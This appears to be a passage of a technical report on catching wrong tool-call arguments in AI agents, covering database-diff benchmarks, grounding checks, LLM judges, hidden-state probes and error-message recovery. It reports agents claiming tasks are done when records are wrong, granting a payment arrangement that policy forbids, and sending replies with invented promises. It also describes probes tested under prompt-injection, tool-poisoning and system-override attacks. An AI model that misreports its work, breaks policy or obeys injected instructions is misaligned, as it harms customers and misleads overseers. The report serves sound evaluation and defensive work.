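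Each task comes with assertions about these differences. An assertion states the kind of change, the table, the values the row must have and the number of matching rows. Any other change fails the task, except changes to fields that Pysklo and colleagues chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

One task shows why the rule matters for wrong objects. Box contains two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the root folder. The agent must delete the misfiled copy. Deleting the copy in the history folder is also a valid call and leaves one copy, but the deleted row has the wrong identifier, so the agent fails the task.

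### A refund on the wrong order

Suppose a customer with two orders, each for 40 dollars, asks for a refund on order 1042. The agent swaps two digits and refunds order 1024. Both orders exist and belong to the customer, so the call passes the schema, existence and ownership checks, and the refund tool reports success.

| Record | Before | Expected after | Actually after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1024 | delivered | delivered | refunded |
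| Order 1042 | delivered | refunded | delivered |
| New refund | none | 40 dollars, order 1042 | 40 dollars, order 1024 |

In the style of Agent-Diff, the assertions for this task would be:

```json
[
  { "diff_type": "updated", "entity": "orders",
    "where": { "id": 1042, "status": "refunded" }, "expected_count": 1 },
  { "diff_type": "added", "entity": "refunds",
    "where": { "order_id": 1042, "amount": 40 }, "expected_count": 1 }
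]
```

Both assertions fail because the comparison finds no matching row for either. The changes to order 1024 would also fail the task on their own, since no assertion accounts for them.

The second safeguard matters if the agent notices its mistake and refunds order 1042 as well. Both assertions then hold, and a check of order 1042 alone would pass the run. But the company has paid 80 dollars instead of 40. Agent-Diff gives such a run no points, even though the agent did everything the customer asked.

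The method needs an expected result for every task, which a company rarely has for live requests. The company can still list the rows that a task may change. If the tool first tries the refund on a copy of the data, a program can reject any change outside that list before the real refund goes through. In this example, the list would contain only order 1042 and one new refund.

### Runs that look finished but left the wrong data

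Microsoft's benchmark ThinkingBox-Bench helps estimate how often a run that looks normal ends with the wrong result. It has 507 tasks from five fictional companies, including a retailer, a hotel chain and a car insurer. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, and each model attempts every task 20 times from the same starting data.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty. To detect this, the benchmark computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the final database and the expected one. If the two hashes differ, the run fails.

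*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark, examines 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. It also counts how many of the failed runs a simpler check would have marked as complete. Each row of the table adds a condition to the row above.

| Condition | Failed runs that met it | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ended with a final message that asked no question | 67,763 | 84.9% |
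| It also made a call that changes data | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| The last tool response contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

So two thirds of the failed runs passed all three conditions. Someone deciding whether to trust a run that looks complete needs a different figure, the share of such runs that failed. Even if all 41,827 successful runs met the three conditions, that share was 56 percent. It would be lower for a strong model, because the mix included several models that failed most of their tasks.

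These conditions are much weaker than a check of the arguments. They cover only the last tool response, and an agent may have ignored an error earlier in the run. Li and colleagues' other analysis suggests that this was common. Averaged over 14 models, about 80 percent of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from.

In another 10 percent, a call changed the data successfully but the result was wrong. In Microsoft's post, which covers an earlier set of 12 models, the share was 12 percent. This class includes changes to the wrong record, wrong values and actions that company policy forbids, and neither source has a separate count of wrong records. The figure is probably too low for wrong changes in general, because a run with both an unrecovered error and a wrong change counts only as a tool error.

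In one of these runs, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay 210 dollars. The agent looked up the right policy and saw that the customer had already had two payment arrangements in 12 months, the maximum for her tier, but it granted a third. Every identifier was correct and every change went through, yet the expected database contained no new arrangement.

The expected database also reflects the benchmark designers' interpretation of the task. In another run, a customer asked for an update on a support ticket about a missing package. The agent found the ticket and reported its status correctly, and the customer thanked it, but the run failed because company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold. Li and colleagues allow only one correct final state per task and exclude tasks with several defensible outcomes, so the method is less suitable for work where people could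 reasonably disagree about the right outcome.

The simulated user may cause some errors. Two language models reviewed 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3 percent for unsupported or contradictory claims, which could include a wrong order number. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

Repeating each task 20 times shows how much a single successful test can hide.

| Model | Success rate per run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
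|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same success rate, but Opus 5 was more consistent. There were almost twice as many tasks that Opus 5 passed on every attempt, although GPT-5.4 solved more tasks at least once. A developer who sees GPT-5.4 refund the right order in a single test has little assurance that it will do so on the next run. Newer versions of some of these models are now available, and the table doesn't show how consistent they are.

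### Errors that the final state does not show

Comparing databases can't detect that an agent read the wrong record. If the agent opens another customer's order and gives the user its delivery date, no record changes. The failed searches for engineers in the SilentProbe study didn't change any records either. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the score doesn't depend on the agent's final message, so an agent that changes the right records can pass even if it tells the user something false. Scoring for the other 30 tasks includes a question about the message, such as whether it discloses confidential information about a hotel.

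A check of the final state can also miss a skipped precaution. An agent that grants a payment extension without verifying the customer's identity may leave the database in the same state as one that first asks for a date of birth. *Willful Disobedience*, which presents a tool for checking agents' logs against the rules in their instructions, makes this point about benchmarks that look only at outcomes.

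The comparison can also miss a mistake that was reversed before the check. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and then reinstates it, the final records may match the expected ones, even though the hotel could have given the room away in the meantime. The comparison can still detect the mistake if the service gives the recreated booking a new identifier, because the change then appears as one deletion and one addition. PocketOS's database was complete again after the recovery, so a comparison made that Sunday could have found nothing wrong.

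Finally, the comparison finds the damaged record but not the call that damaged it. In the refund example, the agent may have mistyped the number in the refund call, or it may have correctly copied 1024 from an earlier search that returned the wrong order. Finding the faulty step in a long run is difficult even for software built to do it. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* cites LongRCA Bench, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs, on which the best method that needed no training identified the exact step 24.1 percent of the time.

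## Tracing an argument to its source: the trajectory-judge refund tests

The refund on order 1024 instead of 1042 passed the schema, existence and ownership checks, because both orders existed and belonged to the customer. Checking the agent's own history can still expose the mistake. If 1024 appears neither in the customer's request nor in any earlier tool result, the agent must have made the number up or miscopied it. A grounding check looks for arguments that appear in neither place, and needs no reference answer or expected database. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built one for a simulated support desk and compared it with language models that judged the same runs.

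### The grounding check

The desk handles refund requests with seven tools. The agent should verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the order is eligible. It then refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case to a person, and replies to the customer. The check goes through the run once:

1. Start a pool with the facts in the request, which here are the customer's email address and the order number.
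2. Take the calls in order, and flag any argument that matches nothing in the pool.
3. If the call succeeded, add every value in its result to the pool. If it failed, add nothing.

In Python, the check might look like this:

```python
def find_ungrounded(request_facts, steps, traced):
    pool = set(request_facts)
    for step in steps:
        for name in traced[step.tool]:
            value = step.args[name]
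            if value not in pool:
                return f"{step.tool}: {name} {value} has no source"
        if step.succeeded:
            pool.update(all_values(step.result))
    return None  # every traced argument has a source
```

The `traced` table lists the arguments to check for each tool, such as email addresses, order numbers, product codes and amounts. It leaves out the reason for an escalation and the text of a reply, because the agent is supposed to write those itself.

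The check has to examine a call's arguments before it adds the result to the pool. Otherwise, a successful lookup of an invented order number would add that number to the pool, and the call would pass. The check adds nothing from failed calls because a message like "order 1077 not found" repeats the invented number.

Suppose Ana asks for a refund on order 1042, a lamp that cost 40 euros and has a 10 percent restocking fee.

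| Call | Traced arguments | In the pool? | Values added |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_customer` | `ana@example.com` | Yes | Customer `C-17` |
| `lookup_order` | `1042` | Yes | Owner `C-17`, product `SKU-LAMP-03`, total 40 |
| `get_policy` | `SKU-LAMP-03` | Yes | 30-day window, 10 percent fee |
| `check_eligibility` | `1042` | Yes | Eligible, 36 euros authorised |
| `issue_refund` | `1024` and `36` | `1024` no, `36` yes | |

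The check flags the last call and identifies the order number as the argument without a source. It would flag the call whether or not order 1024 existed. Mohammadi applied the check to finished runs, but a harness could also apply it before each call and block the refund.

### Correct values that fail and wrong values that pass

A correct value fails the check if the agent had to compute or reformat it. If the eligibility tool had only confirmed that Ana could have a refund, the agent would have had to subtract the fee itself. The number 36 would then not appear in any result, and the check would flag a correct refund. It would also flag `#1042` in place of `1042`, or `2026-06-15` where the user wrote "15 June".

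A developer can reduce these false alarms by converting values to a standard form before comparing them and having tools do the arithmetic. Mohammadi's eligibility tool returns the authorised amount, so a correct agent only has to copy it. The check is less suitable for arguments that an agent normally has to work out, such as a search query or the airport code for a city.

Conversely, the check can accept a wrong value that does have a source. If `get_customer` had returned a list of Ana's orders, 1024 would have been in the pool and the wrong refund would have passed. A number can also match by accident. The 30-day refund window puts 30 in the pool, so the check would accept a refund of 30 euros.

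Another customer's order can also pass the grounding check. In one of the simulation's six scenarios, the customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order. The order number comes from the request, so it is grounded every time the agent uses it.

Two of the seven other rules in Mohammadi's checker catch wrong values of this kind by comparing facts from different steps. The identity rule flags a refund if the order's owner is not the customer the agent verified. The amount rule flags any refund that differs from the authorised amount by a cent or more. A refund of 40 euros to Ana is grounded, because 40 is the order total, but it breaks the amount rule because the desk authorised only 36.

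Neither rule would help if the agent confused Ana's two orders from the start, then looked up order 1024, confirmed its eligibility and refunded the authorised amount. The checker would also need a rule that the refunded order must be the one in the request.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a more thorough way to trace arguments, designed to deal with attacks that plant harmful values in what an agent reads. The method, AuthorityFlow, identifies the facts an argument depends on, looks for evidence of each in the task and the tool results, and records the passage where it found that evidence. The order total and the fee would together support a refund of 36 euros. A refund of 30 euros would not be supported just because the refund window is 30 days. This could solve both problems, but identifying the necessary facts requires judging meaning, which can cause errors that a search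 of the pool cannot make.

An argument can also come from a real source that the agent shouldn't trust, such as a bank account number copied from a fraudulent email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, therefore recommends that logs connect each argument to its source, so that a reviewer can check whether the agent should have relied on that source.

### Planting errors in correct runs

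To get runs with known errors, Mohammadi wrote a script that always follows the desk's procedure. A program then made one change to the script and ran it again on a fresh copy of the desk, so the tool results were real responses to the changed calls. This produced 50 runs for each of six errors, and Mohammadi added 100 correct runs.

| Planted error | Change to the run | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|
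| Invented value | Asks for the policy on a made-up product code | No |
| Wrong amount | Refunds the order total despite a restocking fee | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without confirming eligibility | No |
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes |

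Mohammadi calls the invented product code a "hallucinated argument", although the parameter is real and only its value is fabricated. The wrong amount is also an argument error. So are half of the skipped checks, because a restocking fee made the order total too high a refund.

Four judges based on language models assessed the 400 runs alongside the rules. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards:

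- The reply judge, Qwen2.5-14B, read only the request and the final reply.
- The step judge used the same model, but read every step and had instructions to check each one against the procedure.
- The voting judge took the majority of three step judgements.
- The small step judge, Llama 3.1 8B, had the same instructions as the step judge.

The table gives the percentage of runs that each one flagged.

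| Judge | Invented value | Wrong amount | Invented promise | All planted errors | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Reply judge | 34 | 76 | 50 | 61.3 | 33 |
| Step judge | 100 | 100 | 18 | 85.7 | 0 |
| Voting judge | 100 | 100 | 16 | 84.3 | 1 |
| Small step judge | 94 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |

### Detection rates that came from false alarms

The reply judge seems to have caught a third of the invented values and three quarters of the wrong amounts. In fact it can't have noticed any of them, because these errors left the reply exactly as it was in the correct run. Mohammadi shows this by pairing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

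$$
\Delta = \frac{\text{faulty runs flagged} - \text{matching correct runs flagged}}{\text{number of pairs}}
$$

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct one, and 0 if it can't tell faulty runs from correct ones. The reply judge scored 0 on all four errors that left the reply unchanged.

The judge's detection rates reflect its tendency to flag refunds, even correct ones. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. The wrong amounts occurred only in runs that ended in a refund, so the judge flagged them at a high rate too. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same runs and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge's detection rates on the four errors fell from 34–76 percent to 20–26 percent.

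Comparing the final database with the expected one would have caught the wrong amounts but not the invented product codes, because a policy request changes no records.

The small step judge has an extreme form of the same problem. It had the best detection rate in the table, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it was useless for telling faulty runs from correct ones.

The step judge distinguished faulty runs from correct ones, with a score of 1 on all four errors that left the reply unchanged. But the planted argument errors were fairly easy to spot. The made-up product codes did not exist, so the log showed a failed call. In the runs with a wrong amount, the reply still stated the authorised amount, which contradicted the refund. A made-up value that happened to exist would leave neither of these signs.

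The result also depended on the instructions. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it only to judge the reply, it flagged 32 of the 50 invented values instead of all 50. Even with the full instructions, it mislabelled 35 of the 50 as wrong-tool errors. A developer who used this judge to count errors by kind would greatly undercount invented values.

The step judge was weakest on invented promises, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentioned. These promises are also fabricated content in an argument, because the agent sends its reply through a tool's `text` parameter, but the grounding check doesn't trace free text. The step judge caught nine of the 50, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence about a voucher. Taking a majority vote of three judgements didn't help, because all three were usually wrong in the same way,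 and it raised the time per run from about 10 seconds to 30.

The judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but Mohammadi calculates that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of a company's runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's alarms could be false.

### A rule that fitted the script but not real runs

The eight rules missed every planted wrong-tool error because the repeated lookup used a grounded order number and broke no other rule. Mohammadi afterwards wrote a ninth rule, which requires the calls to follow the script's order exactly. It caught all 50 of these errors and flagged none of the correct runs.

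The ninth rule did much worse on 60 runs in which Qwen2.5-14B acted as the agent. The original checker had passed 47 of them, and the ninth rule flagged 27 of those. In 25 of the flagged runs the agent escalated the case more than once, in 17 it escalated without an eligibility check, and in two it verified the customer twice. In some runs it did more than one of these.

The planted errors were departures from the script, so a rule that copied the script was bound to score perfectly on them. But the script is only one way to handle a case properly. A repeated escalation is untidy but mostly harmless. A looser version of the rule, which allowed extra calls, still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check. The written procedure requires that check before money moves, and an escalation doesn't move any money, so even these runs may not be errors.

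The real runs also limit what the experiment can show about the grounding check. The other 13 runs all failed because the agent stopped too early, and the checker found no ungrounded argument in any of the 60. This suggests that the checker raises few false alarms at a desk where the agent only has to copy values, but it also means that the 100 percent detection rate comes entirely from planted product codes, which the rule would catch by design. Planted errors can also be easier to detect than real ones. With the same instructions, the step judge flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops but only six of the 13 real ones.

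### Judges that have to show evidence

A language-model judge can also report errors that aren't there, and some newer methods try to prevent this by restricting what counts as a finding. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step that caused a failed run. For each suspected error, its judge must quote two conflicting passages word for word, one from the suspected step and the other from the task, the earlier history or the same step. If the judge can't quote both, it must drop the suspected error.

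In one example, a customer wants to change a flight booking and perhaps upgrade to business class, with a budget of 200 dollars. At step 25, the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight. The judge quotes this offer alongside the airline's rule that all flights in a booking must be in the same class. Two steps later, the agent sends an update with `cabin` set to business and the economy price for the return flight. The system charges both flights at the business price, and the payment fails. TRAJDEBUG picks step 25 as the cause, as the human annotators did. A check of the arguments alone would have identified the call at step 27 as the cause, although that call only carried out the plan from step 25.

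A program can confirm that both quotations occur in the log, but not that they conflict. The requirement works better for errors that contradict something in the log, such as a refund on order 1024 when the request mentions 1042. If an agent invents a flight date because the user gave none, there may be no sentence for the judge to quote against it. The grounding check is better at catching this kind of error because it looks for a missing source rather than a contradiction.

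TRAJDEBUG found the exact step in 34.1 percent of failed runs, averaged over seven datasets, compared with 25.7 percent when Qi and colleagues asked the same model directly. It reached 52.8 percent on customer-service runs from τ²-bench and 24.4 percent on much longer programming runs. Without the stage that requires quotations, these figures fell to 46.3 and 20.9 percent. The choice of model also mattered, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 52.5 percent on the customer-service runs with an ordinary prompt.

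Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define ten kinds of failure as formal conditions. A run contains an invalid tool call if

$$
\exists\, n \in N_{\text{call}} : \neg\,\text{schemaOK}(\text{call}_n, \text{spec}_n, \text{response}_n)
$$

Here $N_{\text{call}}$ is the set of steps with a tool call. The condition holds if at least one call doesn't comply with its tool's specification, given the tool's response. Another condition compares a call's tool and arguments with the purpose the agent stated in the previous step. It would apply if the agent said it would refund order 1042 and then passed 1024 as the order number.

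The notation is exact, but a language model decides whether each condition holds. For `schemaOK`, an ordinary validator could check much of this with certainty. The formal structure helps mainly by giving the model one narrow question at a time, along with the relevant steps, and by linking each finding to a particular step.

On 303 runs with planted failures, the method found the exact step in 28 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 18 percent for simpler prompts. Its answers included the correct kind of failure in 42 to 46 percent of cases. Bi and colleagues planted failures from the same ten categories that their conditions define, which probably helped the method. On Who&When, a dataset of failed runs annotated by people, the method with GPT-5.1 did about as well as the better of the two simple prompts. Bi and colleagues say this is partly because the annotations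 mark the first mistake in a run, while their method selects the most damaging one.

Both methods were tested on finished runs. Bi and colleagues also designed theirs to work while an agent is still running, but it took about 25 seconds on a four-step run and 750 seconds on a 120-step run, or roughly six seconds per step. That is a long delay to add before every call.

### Signs of an error inside the model

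A much faster approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers collect activations from many correct and incorrect calls and train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish them. The simplest kind computes

$$
p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)
$$

where $z$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ and $b$ are the weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A high $p$ means that the call is probably wrong. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no delay, and the harness can hold back a suspicious call before it runs.

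Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect wrong tool calls by three open models on calculator-style tasks, in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. They counted a call as wrong if its tool or arguments didn't match a reference call. For GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier judged 86 percent of calls correctly but caught only 53 percent of the wrong ones. Most calls were correct, so approving all of them would have given 76 percent accuracy. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier's accuracy was 74 percent, below the 83 percent that approving every call would have given.

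A better measure for such uneven data is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate probes on 18 open models doing BFCL's single-call tasks. The probes use the activations at the last token of the finished call, and most had an AUROC above 0.80.

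Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on wrong values alone, the most common error in most of their models. These probes reached 0.92 to 0.98 on a larger set of about 35,000 tasks. Probes trained on one set of tasks and tested on the other reached only 0.70 to 0.75 at best, so a developer would probably need to train a probe on labelled calls from their own tools.

False alarms are a serious problem even within one set of tasks. To catch 90 percent of wrong calls, the probes had to flag about 34 percent of correct calls on models with 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60 percent on models with about 8 billion. If an agent made 1,000 calls and 50 were wrong, a probe on one of the larger models would catch 45 of the wrong calls but also flag about 320 correct ones. That is too many to block, although the flagged calls could go to a slower check.

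### Probes under attack

The tests so far used ordinary requests. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (November 2026) examined what happens when somebody tries to mislead the agent. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers can tamper with what the agent reads. They trained probes only on ordinary runs, then tested them on other tasks, both without an attack and under three kinds of attack.

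The labels cover whole steps. A step is labeled correct if its calls match the reference in number, sequence, tool and arguments, and incorrect otherwise. A wrong order number gets the same label as a wrong tool, a missing call or an unnecessary call, so the results don't show how well the probes detect argument errors specifically.

The table gives the AUROC for each model's probe, with the AUROC for token entropy in brackets. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each token as it wrote the call.

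| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.62 (0.80) | 0.70 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.72) |
| Prompt injection | 0.64 (0.82) | 0.70 (0.76) | 0.68 (0.72) |
| Tool poisoning | 0.64 (0.80) | 0.73 (0.76) | 0.71 (0.73) |
| System override | 0.58 (0.78) | 0.43 (0.76) | 0.62 (0.71) |

Tool poisoning and prompt injection, which hides instructions in the data an agent reads, had little effect on the probes. The system-override attack lowered all three scores. For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.43, which is worse than chance, so the probe tended to give correct steps higher error scores than incorrect ones. Token entropy's performance declined much less, and it beat the probe by a statistically significant margin for this model under this attack.

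Yeats and colleagues had found the reverse on BFCL, where probes outperformed a similar measure of the model's uncertainty. One likely reason is that Bhandari and Lingthep read the activations at the last token before the call, when the model had not yet written any arguments. Token entropy is computed from the call itself, so it can reflect uncertainty about a particular order number. Bhandari and Lingthep also trained their probes on far fewer examples, about 1,000 across the three models.

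Probes also require access to the model's activations, which developers can get for open models but not for models offered only through a company's own service. Even an accurate probe of this kind gives only one score for the whole call, without showing which argument is wrong or what the agent should write instead.

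## What agents do after an argument error: experiments on error messages and recovery

After a tool or checker rejects a call, the agent can correct the call, repeat it, ask the user or give up. It can make a sensible correction only if the error message reaches the model, and some harnesses don't pass the message on.

### Errors that never reach the model

An MCP server can report a failure as a protocol error or a tool execution error. A protocol error replaces the result and indicates to the harness that the request itself failed. The Model Context Protocol's developer page *Errors* describes it as an error that "the model never sees". A tool execution error is an ordinary result with `isError` set to `true`.

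Until late 2025, the specification was ambiguous about wrong arguments because it listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors but "invalid input data" as tool execution errors. In *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, the developer fredericbarthelet (2025) proposed classifying both as tool execution errors, using the example of a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. A schema can require the format dd/mm/yyyy, but it can't compare a date with today's, so the tool's own code has to check that the date is in the future.

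Suppose that in August 2025 the agent requests a flight on 12/12/2024. If the server returns a protocol error with the text "Invalid params", the harness may not pass it to the model. The model then gets no sign that the year is wrong and may send another past date. According to the proposal, Cursor typically sent past dates when users gave only a day and month, and sent the same request three times. If the server instead returns a tool execution error with the current date and the requirement that dates be in the future, the model can correct the year.

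The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification published that November included the change, and the current version keeps it. Protocol errors still cover unknown tools and malformed requests, and harnesses may pass these to the model too. The specification only recommends that harnesses show tool execution errors to the model, so a harness can still hide an argument error.

### The same error, delivered in different ways

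A model that receives an error may still not act on it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, kept the text of each error the same and changed how it reached the model. They wrote 60 scenarios for six tools that only look things up, such as flight times and parcels. Each scenario had three versions with different correct responses:

- After a transient error, such as a dropped connection, the model should repeat the call.
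- After a fixable error, which names a value to change, it should call again with the corrected value.
- After an unrecoverable error, such as a refused permission, it should stop and tell the user.

Most argument errors with a clear message count as fixable. Normally the error appears in the tool's result. In one variant, the researchers added a sentence of guidance to that result. For fixable errors, it told the model to call the tool again with the corrected value. In another variant, they removed the failed call and its result from the conversation and restated both in a note after the user's request. A third variant combined the note with the guidance. The table gives the percentage of fixable errors after which the model's next action was correct.

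| Model | Error in tool result | Error with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 93 | 92 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38 | 100 | 87 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 | 98 | 93 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

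The guidance states the correct action, so the high figures with guidance show that models follow an instruction, but they are little evidence of whether a model can diagnose an error by itself. More surprisingly, the note without guidance raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 2 to 95 percent, even though it contains only the failed call and its error, which the model had already received in the ordinary version.

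The low rates in the first column may come from a tendency to stop after errors. When the error appeared in the tool result, every model except Llama-3.1-8B correctly stopped after all 60 unrecoverable errors. Llama corrected 98 percent of fixable errors but stopped after only 2 percent of unrecoverable ones, so testing it only on fixable errors would overstate how well it handles errors.

Removing the failed call made Llama worse still. In 55 of 60 runs, it kept calling the same tool after an unrecoverable error until it reached the turn limit. Adding "Do not call any tool again" had no effect. But when the researchers left the failed call in place and put a new user message after it, Llama stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

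They therefore tested a version that keeps the failed call and puts the note with guidance in a new user message. This second study covered 13 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 percent of unrecoverable errors in the ordinary version, 2 percent when the failed call was removed, and 100 percent in the new version. For most other models, keeping the failed call made little difference.

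The new version also helped in real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent. The researchers inserted errors at 30 points, such as a message that a file had moved to a new path. The share of correct next actions rose from about 21 to 56 percent with one model and from about 23 to 58 percent with another. The 30 points came from only six sessions, and neither study included a leading closed model, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

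### Recognising failures across coding agents

In those experiments, the researchers knew which calls had failed. To use the method with any agent, they built it into an inference engine, the program that runs the model, where software has to recognise failures from the conversation alone. It looks for evidence in this order:

1. It checks for explicit marks, such as `isError: true` in an MCP result or `"success": false` in a result from the coding agent Cline.
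2. For four coding agents (Qwen Code, Codex, Kilo Code and OpenCode), it applies rules taken from recorded sessions. A Qwen Code result that begins "File not found:" is a failure, and so is a Codex result that reports a non-zero exit code.
3. For other agents, it checks whether the result begins with a standard error text, such as `TypeError:` or the first line of a Python error report.

The third rule ignores error words in the middle of a result and fields such as `error: null`, so it avoids the false alarms that a plain search of the logs produces.

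The engine then sorts each failure by its wording. It treats an MCP error as fixable if the message contains a phrase like "is a required property", "is not of type" or "additional properties are not allowed", which covers missing arguments, type errors and invented names. It treats a missing file as ambiguous and adds no guidance, because the agent might need to try another path or tell the user. By the same rules, it would add no guidance to a message like "asked for pages 3 to 40; file has 12", although a person can see what to change.

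The engine's caution limits its benefit. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it gave correct guidance for 30 percent of the explicit errors, wrong guidance for 4 percent and none for the rest. Success on tasks with an explicit error still rose by 14.2 points with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points with models of 32 to 70 billion. A harness that was given the exact kind of each failure scored another 17 to 19 points higher.

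ToolMaze's failures are either temporary or permanent, and the smaller models gained mainly by repeating calls after temporary failures. The engine made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, whose faults include changes to a tool's schema. The evidence that delivery helps with argument errors therefore comes mostly from the model's next action, and less from results on whole tasks.

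Moving an error into a user message also creates a security risk. Models give more weight to user messages than to tool results, so an attacker who can put instructions in an error message gains influence over the agent. Woo and colleagues mentioned this risk but did not test it.

### What the message contains

The wording of the message matters as well. Suppose the agent leaves `output_format` out of its call to the PDF tool:

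```json
{ "path": "/work/march.pdf", "first_page": 3, "last_page": 5 }
```

Suppose also that the application has dropped the list of formats from the schema the model receives, as BoltAI did with another tool. The table shows three error messages for the same mistake and a plausible next call after each.

| Error message | Possible next call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `Invalid input` | Puts the page numbers in quotation marks | Fails: now has two wrong types as well |
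| `Missing field: output_format` | Adds `"output_format": "PDF"` | Fails: the tool accepts only lower case |
| `Missing field: output_format. Allowed values: pdf, png, txt` | Adds `"output_format": "pdf"` | Succeeds |

A model that could read the full schema might recover from any of these messages. The third message could also do harm if the user never mentioned a format, because the agent could pick one without asking. When only the user knows the value, as with a flight date, the message should tell the agent to ask the user.

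In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) measured the effect of differences in error feedback in text-based games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands. A program then ran the plan and reported the first invalid command. The model had four attempts at each of 50 games.

| Message after an invalid command | Solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
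|---|---|---|
| Position of the command | 14 | 8 |
| Position and the command itself | 18 | 9 |
| Position, command and legal commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in JSON | 36 | 29 |

The list of legal commands accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the format made almost no difference. But the list probably helped more than a list of allowed values would in a tool call, since a list of file formats, for example, doesn't show which one the user wants. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open, and the list included "take spork from type 4 chest", which was the winning move and gave the exact name the game required.

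More detail in an error message doesn't always help. Woo and colleagues cite a study of agents that write database queries, in which the database's raw error messages worked about as well as feedback based on its schema. This may be because raw database errors often identify the faulty part of a query. They also cite an audit of MCP servers in which structured fields marked 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures as errors but never gave a cause or a remedy. A harness can therefore follow the specification and still pass on a message as uninformative as "invalid input".

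### First attempts and final results

A benchmark that reports only final success combines two abilities, making a correct call and repairing a wrong one. If $p$ is the share of tasks an agent solves on its first attempt and $r$ is the share of the others that it solves later, its final success rate is

$$
s = p + (1 - p) \times r
$$

Qwen solved 8 of the 50 games on the first attempt with the shortest message and 9 with the full JSON message. We would expect no real difference at this stage, because no error message had yet appeared. It then solved 6 of the remaining 42 games with the short message (14 percent) and 27 of the remaining 41 with the full one (66 percent). The first-attempt rates don't show this improvement, and a reader who saw only the final rates could think the model had become better at planning.

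The distinction also matters for choosing an agent. An agent that gets 72 percent of its calls right on the first try and never recovers from an error has the same final score as Qwen with the full error message. The difference is a few extra calls if the tool runs searches, but if it charges credit cards, the agent with fewer failed attempts is safer.

Results should also include the number of attempts allowed. On 15 of the games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight didn't help either model when the error message gave only the position. With the full message, Qwen's wins rose from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11. Retrying helps little if the agent learns nothing new from the failure. In the SilentProbe study, none of the 11 repeated searches found an accepted term.

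In an older experiment, reported in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured recovery separately. They cut off recorded runs partway, added a faulty call and let the model continue. They concluded that argument errors lowered task completion by over 12 percent in most cases, while wrong tool choices lowered it by less than 8 percent.

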